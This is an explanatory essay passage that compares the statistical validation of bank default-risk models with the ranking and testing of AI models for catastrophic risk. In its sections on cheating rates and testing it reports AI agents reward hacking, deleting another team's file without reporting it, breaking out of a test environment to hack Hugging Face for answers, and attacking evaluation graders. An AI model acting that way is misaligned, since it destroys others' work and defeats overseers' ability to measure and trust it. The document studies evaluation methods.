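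To check the copy, the bank measures how well its order agrees with the agency's. To calculate one such measure, Somers' D, the bank takes every pair of borrowers that the agency placed in different grades, counts the pairs that its own ranking puts in the same order, subtracts those in the opposite order and divides by the total. Suppose the agency puts one firm in its worst grade, two in the middle and two in the best. Of the ten possible pairs, two are of firms in the same grade, which leaves eight. If the bank agrees with the agency on seven and disagrees on one, Somers' D is (7 − 1)/8 = 0.75.

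This is the same calculation as the accuracy ratio for the ten borrowers, except that an agency's opinion replaces the outcome. If the reference has only two categories, default and repayment, Somers' D equals the accuracy ratio.

According to the Basel Committee's researchers, a shadow rating that agrees closely with the agency's rating will have similar ranking quality and calibration, as long as the bank's borrowers resemble those the agency rates. It will also copy the agency's mistakes. The method is reasonable for banks because agencies can test their grades against decades of defaults.

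AI developers have no such record, so nobody can calculate an accuracy ratio for a ranking of models by their risk of catastrophe. Researchers can only measure how well one stand-in for danger agrees with another.

### What rankings of AI models rest on

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, is a widely used ranking of models' general ability. No single benchmark covers every model, because developers stop reporting old ones that have become too easy. The index therefore combines many benchmarks, estimating the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model at the same time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method.

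A simple version, the Rasch model, shows how this works:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

Suppose an old model gets 80% on an easy test and 20% on a hard one. Its odds of success are 4 to 1 on the easy test and 1 to 4 on the hard one, so its odds are 16 times better on the easy test. A new model has taken only the hard test, where it gets 50%, or odds of 1 to 1. If the same ratio holds for the new model, its predicted odds on the easy test are 16 to 1, or about 94%. The old model's results link the two tests, so researchers can place the new model on the same scale without giving it the easy test.

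The units of such a scale are a convention. Epoch sets its units by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers describe AI capability. *Frontier Lag* also uses matching cut-offs on three scales. These are 12 points on Epoch's index, 94.7 on the Arena scale, which comes from people's votes on pairs of answers, and 5.0 on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. There is no fixed conversion between these units, so the paper matched the cut-offs by percentile in its sample.

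METR's time horizons do have a natural unit. A model with a four-hour time horizon completes about half of the METR tasks that take skilled people four hours. Forecasters often extrapolate these figures, but an hour of software work isn't a unit of danger, and neither is a point on Epoch's index.

Tests of specific dangers are closer to the threat models in safety frameworks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) lists some common ones. LAB-Bench covers practical biology research, and the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy tests knowledge that might interest people planning biological, chemical or cyber attacks. Many cyber tests are "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a simulated system and find a hidden string of characters. All these tests still leave out many of the obstacles an attacker would face, such as obtaining restricted materials.

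### Whether the rankings agree

Indices of general capability rank models in much the same order. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) compares its index with Epoch's, which uses different benchmarks. The rank correlation across 118 model versions is 0.97, where 1 would mean an identical order. *Messier* (2026), a collection of test results for AI agents, fits a Rasch model and also finds an order in line with Epoch's, using 74 AI models for general ability and 56 for coding.

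These results are less reassuring than they look, because models are easy to rank when they span several years of rapid progress. Suppose there are 120 models in six generations of 20, and two indices agree perfectly on the order of the generations but rank the models within each generation in unrelated orders. The expected rank correlation between the indices is still 0.97. Yet they would not help a developer find out whether its new model is more dangerous than a rival's model from the same month. Researchers could test for this problem by calculating the correlation separately for models released within a few months of each other.

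Agreement on general ability is also weak evidence about specific dangers. The Frontier Model Forum recommends general tests partly because they correlate with performance in specialised fields, but warns that models with similar general scores can differ in a narrow area that matters for risk. A model with a new ability, such as operating a computer, may also be more useful to an attacker than its predecessor, even if it scores lower on benchmarks.

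### Checking tests against people

Researchers can check benchmark rankings with human uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people perform a task. One group of novices has access to a model and another works without it. Both groups attempt a safe simulation of part of an attack, such as a series of laboratory procedures, and the researchers compare their success rates. If benchmark scores are a good guide to danger, models with higher scores should help novices more.

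Testing that claim takes many participants. Suppose 10% of novices succeed without a model and 20% succeed with one. A trial would need about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. With 50 in each group, the 95% interval around the ten-point difference would run from about −4 to +24 points. Distinguishing between two helpful models would usually take even more people, since the difference between them is likely to be smaller than the difference between having a model and having none.

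The trial would also have to include several models. Three models can be ranked in six ways, so a benchmark would match the trial's ranking by luck one time in six. With five models, that chance falls to one in 120. The high correlations between capability indices can't substitute for such a trial, because they only measure how closely tests agree with other tests.

A trial of a single model can't test a ranking, but it can show what a benchmark score means in practice. The Frontier Model Forum suggests using trial results, when available, to choose the score at which a cheaper test should cause concern. This is a step towards calibration. If a model with a score of 60 doubled novices' success rate, a developer could link one score to a measured effect, which it couldn't do without the trial, but it still wouldn't know how many people would attempt an attack.

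### Cheating rates and ordinary use

Researchers can also rank models by how they behave. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of reward hacking, or cheating on a task to get credit for it. The score is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios are set in 11 environments, and the company repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

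The scores for 20 models range from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Chance can't explain a gap that large, but it could easily explain the one between Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which scored 1.1%. Even with 1,000 runs per model, those rates would mean 8 cases of cheating for Astra and 11 for Sol.

A company choosing an agent wants to know how often it would cheat on the company's own tasks, and that rate is unlikely to match the one in Gray Swan's scenarios. If only 2% of the company's tasks offered an opportunity to cheat like those in the test, and the agents never cheated on the rest, Gemini 3.8 Flash would cheat on about 1.3% of tasks and Astra on 0.016%. The agents' order and the ratio between their rates would stay the same.

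The order is more stable, but a different mix of tasks can reverse it when models have different weaknesses. Suppose agent P cheats on 2% of coding tasks and 20% of office tasks, while agent Q cheats on 10% and 4%. In a test with equal numbers of each, P looks worse, at 11% against 7%. For a software company whose work is 90% coding, P is better, at 3.8% against 9.4%. A reversal would take a very unusual mix of tasks when the gap is as wide as the one between Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash, but it could easily happen among models with scores of a few per cent.

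Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on groups of AI agents, using six frontier models and 20,111 agents, and found that cheating rates depended heavily on the setting. When agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work and it was empty, 33% cheated in the first round. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Some agents that rarely cheated alone did so most of the time after seeing a teammate do it. An agent's low cheating rate when working alone may therefore be a poor guide to how it behaves in a team.

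Other tests on the tracker offer a small check on whether order and size carry over from one danger to another. For chemical and biological misuse, Gray Swan measures the chance that one attempt to get past a model's safeguards succeeds. Its recent reports include all three scores for these models:

| Model | Chemical safeguards broken | Biological safeguards broken | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
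| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

The models rank in the same order in every column, although three models, two of them from one company, are a very small sample. The ratios vary, with Neon's rate ten times Astra's for cheating, four times for chemical safeguards and twice for biological ones. A rate per attempt is also different from the chance that a determined person succeeds. If attempts were independent, someone who made 100 of them would have a 95% probability of getting past Astra's biological safeguards and a 99.8% probability of getting past Neon's. The order would be the same, but it would matter little to a developer deciding whether either model was safe enough.

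Some people think that cheating on minor tasks is a warning about serious ones. The headline of Cawley (2026) is *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Some evidence supports this view. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, mentions research that Anthropic published in August, in which models that learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehaviour. It also describes a July incident in which OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test. These are reasons to take a high score seriously, but they don't show that 20 models would rank in the same order for serious misconduct.

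Records from ordinary use might show whether Gray Swan's ranking holds there if they included the number of tasks. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents, and its classifier labels 217 of them as reward hacking. The reports are unverified, and their number depends on how many people use an agent and how many complain. An agent with ten times as many users could have more reports even if it misbehaves less often. Comparing Gray Swan's ranking with ordinary use would require sampling each agent's work on similar tasks and checking it for cheating.

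### How testing can break a ranking

If a testing error lowers every model's score by the same amount, the ranking stays the same. A ranking becomes unreliable when errors affect some models more than others, or when they are large compared with the real differences between models.

A saturated test, on which the best models score close to full marks, leaves little room for real differences to show. The new model described earlier scored 50% on the hard test and 94% on the easy one. A better model with four times its odds of success would score 80% on the hard test, a lead of 30 points, and 98.5% on the easy test, a lead of about four. If each test had 100 questions, random variation would put the two models level or in the wrong order at least one time in twenty on the easy test, and almost never on the hard one. If a few answers in the easy test's key are wrong, the remaining gap may mainly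 reflect which model gives the same wrong answers as the key.

Developers can write harder tests, as Anthropic has had to do, but then they need a way to link the new scores to the old scale. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which measures the price of AI services relative to their quality, first sets its scale using ten "anchor" benchmarks with results for many models, then adds the other benchmarks. This stops a new test with few results from distorting comparisons between old and new models.

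Weak elicitation, or failing to get a model's best performance, lowers some models' scores more than others. Say model R can solve 60% of a set of biology problems and model S can solve 45%. If R refuses a third of the problems because of its safety training and S refuses none, R scores 40% and appears less capable. But if someone removes R's refusals, R will be the more capable model. The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing versions of a model with reduced refusals and using the same prompting methods for every model in a comparison.

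An agent's score can also depend on its scaffold, the software that lets it run programs and keep notes. *Messier* keeps the scaffold with the highest success rate for each model on each benchmark. This reduces the risk of underestimating a model that one scaffold doesn't suit, but it favours models that researchers have tried with many scaffolds, because each trial is another chance of a lucky result.

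Cheating, by contrast, can raise scores. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every model it checked tried to cheat in some of its cyber tests, for example by searching the internet for solutions or attacking the system that ran the test. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports no clear relationship between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat. A weaker model that cheats successfully can therefore rank above a stronger one. AISI reviews its records by hand to catch cheating. It says that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, has also found agents using leaked solutions and exploiting the grading software in its own tests.

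### Comparing a new model with what already exists

Despite these problems, developers often only need to show that a new model is no riskier than one they have already accepted. The Frontier Model Forum calls this a relative capability assessment and bases it on scores from tests in subjects such as biology. If a new model scores about the same as one that needed safeguards, the developer can release it with the same safeguards under this approach.

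The argument is strongest when the new model scores lower on every relevant test, because the developer doesn't have to decide how much a gain in one skill offsets a loss in another. It works less well when the new model scores slightly higher than the earlier one. The Forum accepts small increases without an in-depth assessment if the model is far from any dangerous level, but judging that distance requires some knowledge of the size of the differences between models, not just their order. Developers should also keep comparing new models with the one they examined in depth. If they compare each model only with the last and allow it to score 5% higher, the tenth successor can score 63% higher than the original without triggering a new assessment.

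Marginal-risk arguments compare a model with whatever else is available, not just with the company's own models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies this to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A new open model adds little risk if it only repeats abilities that are already cheap and easy to get. The framework therefore proposes the strictest checks for open models that exceed the best closed ones, standard checks for those that match them, and lighter checks for those well below.

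This makes sense as a guide to one developer's decision, because withholding a model prevents little harm if attackers can use an equally good one. But the answer depends on the baseline. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), developers variously compare their models with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or a competitor's. The paper repeats a warning by Alaga and Chen (2025) about a "boiling frog" effect, in which total risk rises unnoticed because the baseline rises with it. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) similarly criticise comparisons with earlier AI systems, which they think can gradually normalise intolerable risks.

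Alder, the safest of the three models in the earlier example, has a 0.02% chance of causing a catastrophe this year, and the cut-off for safeguards is 0.1%. Suppose rival companies then release a series of models, each 25% riskier than the one before, and each company calls its increase negligible. The eighth model after Alder has a risk of 0.12%, above the cut-off, though no company has released a model much riskier than those already available.

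OpenAI's framework avoids this drift by comparing its models with the tools of 2021. With a fixed baseline, however, a developer may have to restrict a model whose abilities are already freely available elsewhere, losing its benefits while preventing little harm. A developer could report both the risk relative to today's alternatives, to help it decide what its own safeguards can achieve, and the risk relative to 2021, so that governments can see how much the whole industry has added.

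## Testing whether probabilities match outcomes

A bank that assigns each of 200 loans a 5% probability of default within a year expects 10 defaults. If 12 loans default, the difference is probably due to chance, but if 40 do, the estimate was almost certainly too low. Calibration tests are meant for the cases in between, where it is harder to tell whether chance explains the difference.

Each test begins with a null hypothesis, usually that the bank's PDs are correct. The tester then works out the p-value, the chance of a result at least as bad as the actual one if the null hypothesis is true. If the p-value is below a level fixed beforehand, often 5% or 1%, the PDs fail.

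Suppose a bank has three grades of loans and the year turns out like this:

| Grade | Loans | PD | Expected defaults | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 0.5% | 2.5 | 4 |
| B | 300 | 2% | 6 | 9 |
| C | 200 | 5% | 10 | 17 |
| All | 1,000 | | 18.5 | 30 |

The grades are in the right order, with default rates of 0.8%, 3% and 8.5%. But each grade had at least 1.5 times as many defaults as the bank expected.

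### One grade at a time

The binomial test checks a single grade. Its null hypothesis is that the grade's PD is correct, and the alternative is that the PD is too low. If defaults are independent, the p-value for k defaults among n loans is

P(k or more defaults) = Σ C(n, i) × PD^i × (1 − PD)^(n − i), summed from i = k to n

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i loans out of n. The p-values are 24% for grade A, 15% for B and 2.4% for C, so only C fails at the 5% level.

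Testing many grades produces false alarms. The Basel Committee's researchers point out that a bank testing twenty grades at the 5% level should expect one to fail even if every PD is right. With three grades, the chance of at least one false alarm is up to 14%. A common remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of tests, which lowers the limit here to 1.7%, and all three grades then pass.

### All grades at once

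The Hosmer-Lemeshow test avoids this problem by combining the grades. Its null hypothesis is that all the PDs are correct, and its statistic is

T = Σ (defaults − n × PD)² / (n × PD × (1 − PD)), summed over the grades

The three grades contribute 0.90, 1.53 and 5.16, which add up to 7.59. For three grades with PDs set in advance, the 5% critical value is 7.81, so the bank narrowly passes.

A test of the total number of defaults gives a different verdict. The bank expected 18.5 defaults with a standard deviation of 4.23, and it had 30:

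z = (30 − 18.5) / 4.23 = 2.7

If the bank's estimated probabilities of default were right and defaults were independent, an excess of defaults this large would occur less than 1% of the time, so the bank fails the test.

The tests disagree because the Hosmer-Lemeshow statistic squares each gap, which discards its direction. If there had been 1 default in grade A and 3 in grade B, instead of 4 and 9, the gaps would have been the same size in the other direction and T would still be 7.59. But the total would have been 21 defaults, close to the expected 18.5. The Hosmer-Lemeshow test has to allow for errors in any combination of directions, so it has a high critical value. The test of the total checks for one kind of error, which is the kind the bank made here. The square of its z-score is 7.40, so the overall excess accounts for nearly all of the 7.59. But a bank could pass the test of the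 total with one PD far too high and another far too low.

Spiegelhalter's test, from 1986, uses the Brier score. If every loan's probability p is correct, the score has a known average and variance, and the tester checks whether the actual score is too far from that average. With y equal to 1 for a default and 0 for a repayment, the test statistic is

z = Σ (y − p)(1 − 2p) / √[Σ (1 − 2p)² × p(1 − p)]

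The bank's expected Brier score is 0.0179 and its actual score is 0.0285, which gives z = 2.7 again. When probabilities are low, 1 − 2p is close to 1, so the formula is almost the same as the test of the total. Errors in different grades can therefore cancel out, as they can in that test.

### Old data and new data

The critical value for the Hosmer-Lemeshow test depends on its degrees of freedom, roughly the number of separate ways the estimates could miss. If the bank set its PDs before the year began, the test has one degree of freedom per grade. If an analyst tests a model on the same data used to fit it, the usual number is the number of groups minus two, because fitting has already pulled the probabilities towards the outcomes. With ten groups, the 5% critical value is 18.3 for new data and 15.5 for the fitting data.

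The "minus two" is a rule of thumb. *A Generalized Hosmer-Lemeshow Goodness-of-Fit Test for a Family of Generalized Linear Models* (2020) explains that Hosmer and Lemeshow chose it after running simulations, because the exact distribution was more complicated. The rule can fail badly when models are fitted with a penalty that discourages extreme estimates, which analysts often use when they have little data. For one such model for diagnosing glaucoma, *Shrinkage invalidates the Hosmer-Lemeshow test* (2026) finds that the test almost always rejects correct models at the penalty a standard procedure selects.

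Passing the test on new data can be misleading too. *A Cross‐Nationally Validated Nomogram for Cardiometabolic Multimorbidity in Overweight/Obese Older Adults* describes a disease model built on Chinese patients. The model passed the Hosmer-Lemeshow test on American data (p = 0.577), although 1.5 times as many people fell ill as it predicted. The paper attributes this to the test's limited power to detect an error in the overall level of predicted risk. That explanation can be right only if there were few cases. For a gap that large to produce a test statistic as low as the reported 6.6, the model would have to have predicted about 25 cases or fewer.

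### What a common shock does

All the tests so far assume that defaults are independent, but a common shock such as a recession links them. The Basel Committee's researchers calculated how much this affects the test for loans with a PD of 1%, using the same model of linked borrowers as the Basel capital formula. The table shows how many defaults it takes to reject the PD at the 1% significance level.

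| Asset correlation | 1,000 loans (10 expected defaults) | 10,000 loans (100 expected defaults) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (independent) | 19 | 125 |
| 5% | 35 | 322 |
| 10% | 49 | 470 |
| 20% | 77 | 755 |

Asset correlation is ρ in the capital formula. The correlation between defaults is much lower, at 0.9% when asset correlation is 10% and 2.4% when it is 20%. The researchers give 0.5% to 3% as the typical range for default correlation, so the last two rows are realistic.

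More loans make the test much more sensitive if defaults are independent. Going from 1,000 loans to 10,000 lowers the default rate needed to reject the forecast from 1.9% to 1.25%. With an asset correlation of 10%, it only falls from 4.9% to 4.7%, because all the loans reflect the same single year of economic conditions.

With 1,000 loans and an asset correlation of 10%, a tester who ignores the correlation would reject a correct default probability estimate of 1% in about 14% of years, instead of the intended 1%. A tester who accounts for the correlation would reject the estimate only if there were at least 49 defaults. If the true default probability were 2%, the chance of that many defaults would be only about 7%.

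Correlation could also explain the three-grade bank's result. With an asset correlation of 10% and correct PDs, the bank would have 30 or more defaults in about one year in six. In a moderately bad year, the three grades would have about 4, 10 and 16 defaults, almost exactly what happened. One year of data can't show whether the bank's PDs were too low or the economy was worse than usual.

Clustering can also hide an underestimate. With an asset correlation of 20%, a portfolio with a true PD of 1% has a default rate below 0.5% in about half of all years, and very high rates in a few. A bank that claimed a PD of 0.5% would look accurate or even cautious about half the time.

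In an example from Blöchlinger, the default rates of companies rated by Standard & Poor's before 2001 implied that 2.29% of a group of 1,174 companies would default in 2001, but 4.09% did. If defaults were independent, that would be a miss of 4.1 standard deviations, which should almost never happen. But with a modest asset correlation of 6%, the p-value rises to 22%.

### Several years of defaults

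A bank can get around some of this by treating each year as one observation. The normal test does so for a single grade. Its null hypothesis is that the true PD was no higher than the forecast in any year. With d for each year's default rate and T for the number of years, it uses

z = Σ (d − PD) / (√T × τ)

where τ is the standard deviation of the yearly gaps between d and PD. Because τ comes from the observed swings between years, defaults within a year can be correlated, as long as the years are independent of each other.

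Suppose a bank has 1,000 loans each year with a probability of default (PD) of 1%, and over five years it has 5, 8, 35, 18 and 9 defaults. The total is 75, but 50 were expected. If all the defaults were independent, z would be 3.6 and the PD would clearly fail. In the normal test, the bad third year raises both the total and τ, the estimated standard deviation of the yearly default rates, so z is only 0.9 and the PD passes.

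The traffic lights test, proposed by Blochwitz, Hohl and Wehn, has the same null hypothesis but gives each year a colour. In the Basel Committee's version, a year is green if defaults are no higher than expected, and yellow, orange or red as they rise above that. The cut-offs are set so that 30% of years should be yellow, 15% orange and 5% red if the PD is right and defaults are independent. The tester then checks whether the mix of colours is too unlikely under the null hypothesis. The bank above passes with three green years and two red ones. No five-year record with two or more green years can fail at the 5% level. The test also treats all red years alike, so a year with 35 defaults counts the same as one with 18.

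The researchers simulated both tests with 1,000 borrowers over five years. In the runs below, every true probability of default (PD) was higher than the forecast, by 0.05 percentage points for low PDs and 0.5 points for high ones. The figures show how often each test missed the error at the 5% significance level.

| Forecast PDs | Defaults | Normal test missed | Traffic lights test missed |
|---|---|---|---|
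| 0.1% to 0.6% | Independent | 84% | 78% |
| 0.1% to 0.6% | Correlated | 93% | 87% |
| 1% to 6% | Independent | 37% | 37% |
| 1% to 6% | Correlated | 86% | 76% |

The traffic lights test did better in the last row partly because it was too strict. It rejected the PDs in 11% of the runs where they were right.

The researchers concluded that "no really powerful tests of adequate calibration" were available, and that correlation seemed to make it impossible to develop them. They suggested using the binomial test as an early warning. If a rating system failed the test, supervisors would examine it more closely without immediately threatening its approval.

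Blöchlinger is more hopeful that evidence can build up over time. A good forecaster accounts for last year's surprise in this year's forecast, so errors in different years should be uncorrelated. Using ten years of data and allowing for correlation within each year, he could not reject the overall level of Standard & Poor's default probabilities, but he did reject their shape, because defaults were more concentrated in the worst grades than the probabilities implied. His method is an improvement, but it gains power only with more years of data.

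### What supervisors use now

Under the European Central Bank's *Instructions for reporting the validation results of internal models* (2019), the largest euro-area banks, which the ECB supervises, must run a Jeffreys test every year on each grade and on the whole portfolio. The null hypothesis is that the bank's estimated probability of default (PD) is high enough. The test starts from a standard, deliberately vague prior distribution for the true default rate and updates it with the year's results. After D defaults among N borrowers, the updated distribution is a beta with parameters D + ½ and N − D + ½. The p-value is the probability, under that distribution, that the true default rate is below the bank's PD.

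For the three-grade bank, the p-value is about 2% for grade C and 0.6% for the portfolio, so the bank would fail at the 5% level on both. The Jeffreys test gives a p-value even for a grade with no defaults. But it still assumes that defaults are independent, so it doesn't account for common shocks, and because it is one-sided, a bank whose PDs are far too high will pass. The ECB says it will consider the limits of such tests when interpreting the results, particularly for small samples. Banks also report how often staff overrode the model's ratings and whether its AUC has fallen since development, so supervisors don't have to rely on the p-values alone.

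### Backtesting trading losses

Banks can test their estimates of trading losses much more effectively. Each day, a bank calculates its value-at-risk, an amount that its losses should stay below on 99% of days. A day with a bigger loss is called an exception. Over a year of about 250 trading days, a bank with an accurate model should have two or three exceptions.

The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) turned the number of exceptions into a capital requirement. The current version, in the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, keeps the same zones, though the yellow zone is now called amber. Supervisors multiply the bank's own measure of risk by a factor that rises with the number of exceptions:

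| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 1.50 |
| Amber | 5 to 9 | 1.70 to 1.92 |
| Red | 10 or more | 2.00 |

A bank in the red zone must hold a third more capital than one in the green zone, and its supervisor may stop it from using the model. A trading desk can no longer use its model after more than 12 exceptions in a year at the 99% level, or more than 30 at the 97.5% level.

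There are three zones because no single cut-off works well. Assuming independent days, the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* calculates that an accurate model has five or more exceptions 10.8% of the time, so failing every bank at that point would reject many accurate models. But a model whose value-at-risk covers only 98% of days still falls in the green zone 43.9% of the time, and one that covers 97% does so 12.8% of the time. The shortfall in coverage is larger than it sounds, because a bank with normally distributed trading results would have to raise its value-at-risk by nearly 25% to go from 97% coverage to 99%.

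In the 1996 framework, the burden was on a bank in the yellow zone to show that its model was sound if it wanted to avoid the extra capital. It could do this by explaining each exception, for example by showing that markets had been unusually volatile. In the red zone, the supervisor would normally presume a fault in the model. The current rules also count a day as an exception if the bank can't produce its value-at-risk or its profit and loss, so missing data can't improve its record.

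The method works because the bank makes a new forecast every day and finds out the next day whether it was right. If markets become more volatile on Monday, the bank can raise Tuesday's value-at-risk, whereas a bank that sets 1,000 default probabilities in January has already made all its forecasts when a recession starts in March. Trading days are not perfectly independent either, and the Basel Committee accepted that one sudden change in markets could cause several exceptions, but 250 trading days still provide far more independent information than one year of loans.

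A trading desk collects 250 daily results in a year, but in credit risk ten yearly default rates count as a long record. Even 250 yearly rates would be too few to test the capital formula for loans, which is meant to cover losses in all but one year in a thousand.

### Who has to prove what

Except for the zones for trading losses, the tests in this section treat the bank's PDs as correct unless the data are strong enough to reject them, so a bad estimate passes more easily when there is less data. *Benchmarking Goodness-of-Fit and Calibration Algorithms for Logistic Regression Classifiers* (2026) cautiously describes a pass as "no evidence of poor fit", but a bank or an AI developer may be tempted to call the same result validation.

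Suppose an AI developer forecasts a 10% chance of crossing each of six capability thresholds for the first time this year, when the true chance is 30%. Even if the crossings are independent, the forecasts fail a binomial test at the 5% level only if three or more thresholds are crossed, so they would pass 74% of the time despite being three times too low. Sixty such forecasts would pass less than 2% of the time.

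A regulator could instead require the developer to show that the true chance is below 30%. But if the true chance were 30%, there would still be a 12% chance of no crossings in six forecasts. A developer with no crossings in six forecasts would therefore fail to prove its case at the 5% level, and would need at least nine forecasts without a crossing. With only six forecasts, the result depends mostly on which side has the burden of proof.

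Before any outcomes are known, an assessor can calculate how large an error the test would probably catch. For the six forecasts of 10%, the true chance of each event would have to be almost 60% for the developer to have an 80% chance of failing the test.

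## Estimating a risk that has not yet happened

A bank that lends to governments or to other banks may go years without a default. If it estimated PDs by counting defaults, these borrowers would get a PD of 0%, and the Basel formula would require no capital against their loans. Bankers call such a group of loans a low-default portfolio. The Basel II rules require banks to add a margin of conservatism to their estimates, which covers likely errors and is larger when the data are worse. *Estimating Probabilities of Default for Low Default Portfolios* (Pluto and Tasche, 2005) proposes a way to calculate a cautious PD when there are few defaults or none.

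### Pooling with riskier borrowers

Their method, called most prudent estimation, assumes that a bank has ranked its grades correctly. In their example, the bank has 100 borrowers in grade A, the safest, 400 in grade B and 300 in grade C, the riskiest, and nobody defaults in a year. If the ranking is right, A's PD can't be higher than B's or C's. The most pessimistic possibility for A is therefore that all three PDs are equal, in which case the bank can treat its 800 borrowers as one group.

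If n borrowers each have a PD of p and defaults are independent, the chance of a year without defaults is (1 − p)^n. The bank chooses a confidence level γ, such as 90%, and rules out every p that would give such a year a chance below 1 − γ. The highest p that remains is the upper confidence bound:

(1 − p)^n = 1 − γ, so p = 1 − (1 − γ)^(1/n)

For grade A, the sample is 800 borrowers and the 90% bound is 0.29%. For grade B, the bank pools B with C but leaves out A, whose borrowers may be safer. For grade C, it uses only C's 300 borrowers.

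| Grade | Borrowers | 90% bound from the grade alone | 90% bound after pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 2.28% | 0.29% |
| B | 400 | 0.57% | 0.33% |
| C | 300 | 0.76% | 0.76% |

Pooling cuts A's bound by a factor of eight and B's by more than 40%. It doesn't change C's bound, because there is no riskier grade to pool C with. The bank also can't use the method to check the ranking. Suppose A's true PD is 2% and borrowers in B and C never default. The chance of a year without defaults is then 13%, and after such a year the bank would report a bound for A of 0.29%, about a seventh of the true figure.

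If there are a few defaults, the bank replaces (1 − p)^n with the binomial probability of having at most that many. Pluto and Tasche work through a year with two defaults in B and one in C. They also repeat both calculations with an asset correlation of 12%, the lowest value in the Basel II formula for companies. These are the 90% bounds:

| Grade | No defaults, independent | Three defaults, independent | No defaults, correlated | Three defaults, correlated |
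|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.29% | 0.83% | 0.86% | 2.50% |
| B | 0.33% | 0.95% | 0.96% | 2.77% |
| C | 0.76% | 1.29% | 1.89% | 3.19% |

Grade A's bound almost triples after the three defaults, though none of them was in A, because the bank has pooled A with the grades that had them. Correlation raises C's bound from 0.76% to 1.89% even with no defaults, since everyone may have repaid only because it was a good year. A longer record lowers C's bound a great deal, to 0.26% after five years without defaults if each year is only weakly linked to the next.

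### A grade with one member

An AI developer could rank its models by danger and apply the same method. The newest and most capable model would usually be the riskiest grade, and that grade would have one member. If a trial is one year of use and the model gets through its first year without causing a catastrophe, n is 1 and the bound is

1 − (1 − γ)^1 = γ

The upper bound on the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 90% at 90% confidence and 50% at 50% confidence. Because the bound equals the confidence level the developer chose, the developer learns nothing about the model from it.

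The method works a little better for older models. Suppose a developer has released ten models of increasing danger, and each has had one harmless year. The 90% bound is 21% for the safest model, 68% for the second most dangerous and 90% for the most dangerous. The bounds differ because a model's harmless year is also evidence about the safer models, but not about the more dangerous ones. A developer that keeps releasing more capable models therefore starts again from one trial with each new model, at the time when it has to decide on safeguards.

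### What counts as a trial

With no events, the number of independent trials needed to show that the chance per trial is below p is

n = ln(1 − γ) / ln(1 − p)

At 95% confidence, showing that an event's probability is below 1% requires 299 trials without the event. A bound of 0.1% requires 2,995 and a bound of 0.01% requires 29,956, or roughly 3/p for a bound of p. If the event occurs once, the 1% bound requires 473 trials. In the earlier example, a model needed safeguards if its yearly chance of causing a catastrophe was above 0.1%. To show from experience alone that a model was below that cut-off, the developer would need 2,995 independent model-years without a catastrophe.

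Makers of self-driving cars have the same problem. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) estimates that human drivers have at most about one fatal accident per 250 million kilometres. To show with 95% confidence that it matches that rate, a self-driving car would have to drive about 750 million kilometres without a fatal accident. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) compares classical and Bayesian calculations and finds the required mileage "prohibitively high" in all its examples.

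An AI developer has many more users than a carmaker has test cars, but counting each user as a trial does not lower the bound on next year's total risk if the number of users stays the same. Suppose 100 million people use a model for a year without a catastrophe. The 95% upper bound on the chance that a given user causes one in a year is then about 3 in 100 million. If another 100 million people use the model next year, the bound on the chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the per-user bound and n is the number of users. This equals the confidence level γ, here 95%, which is the same bound the developer would get by counting the whole year as one trial.

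Dividing a safety record into smaller units, such as conversations, helps only if the next deployment is smaller than the record. After ten million harmless conversations, the 95% upper bound on the chance of a catastrophe in the next 100,000 is 3%. Developers usually do the opposite, releasing a model to a small group first and then to a much larger one.

Most conversations aren't trials of the danger. For example, a user asking for a recipe has no opportunity to start a pandemic. If only 20 of the 100 million users seriously tried to make a biological weapon, n is 20 and the 95% upper bound on the risk is 14% per attempt. A developer may not know how many users made such an attempt.

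The attempts are not independent either. Everyone uses the same model with the same safeguards, so a published jailbreak (a prompt that gets past the safeguards) may work for every attacker at once. A larger sample then helps less, as it does when defaults are linked. *Bayesian estimation of probabilities of default for low default portfolios* (Tasche, 2011) gives an example with one default. Going from 125 borrowers to 2,000 lowers the 90% bound by a factor of 16 if borrowers are independent, but only by a factor of seven if their asset correlation is 18%.

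### The confidence level and the prior

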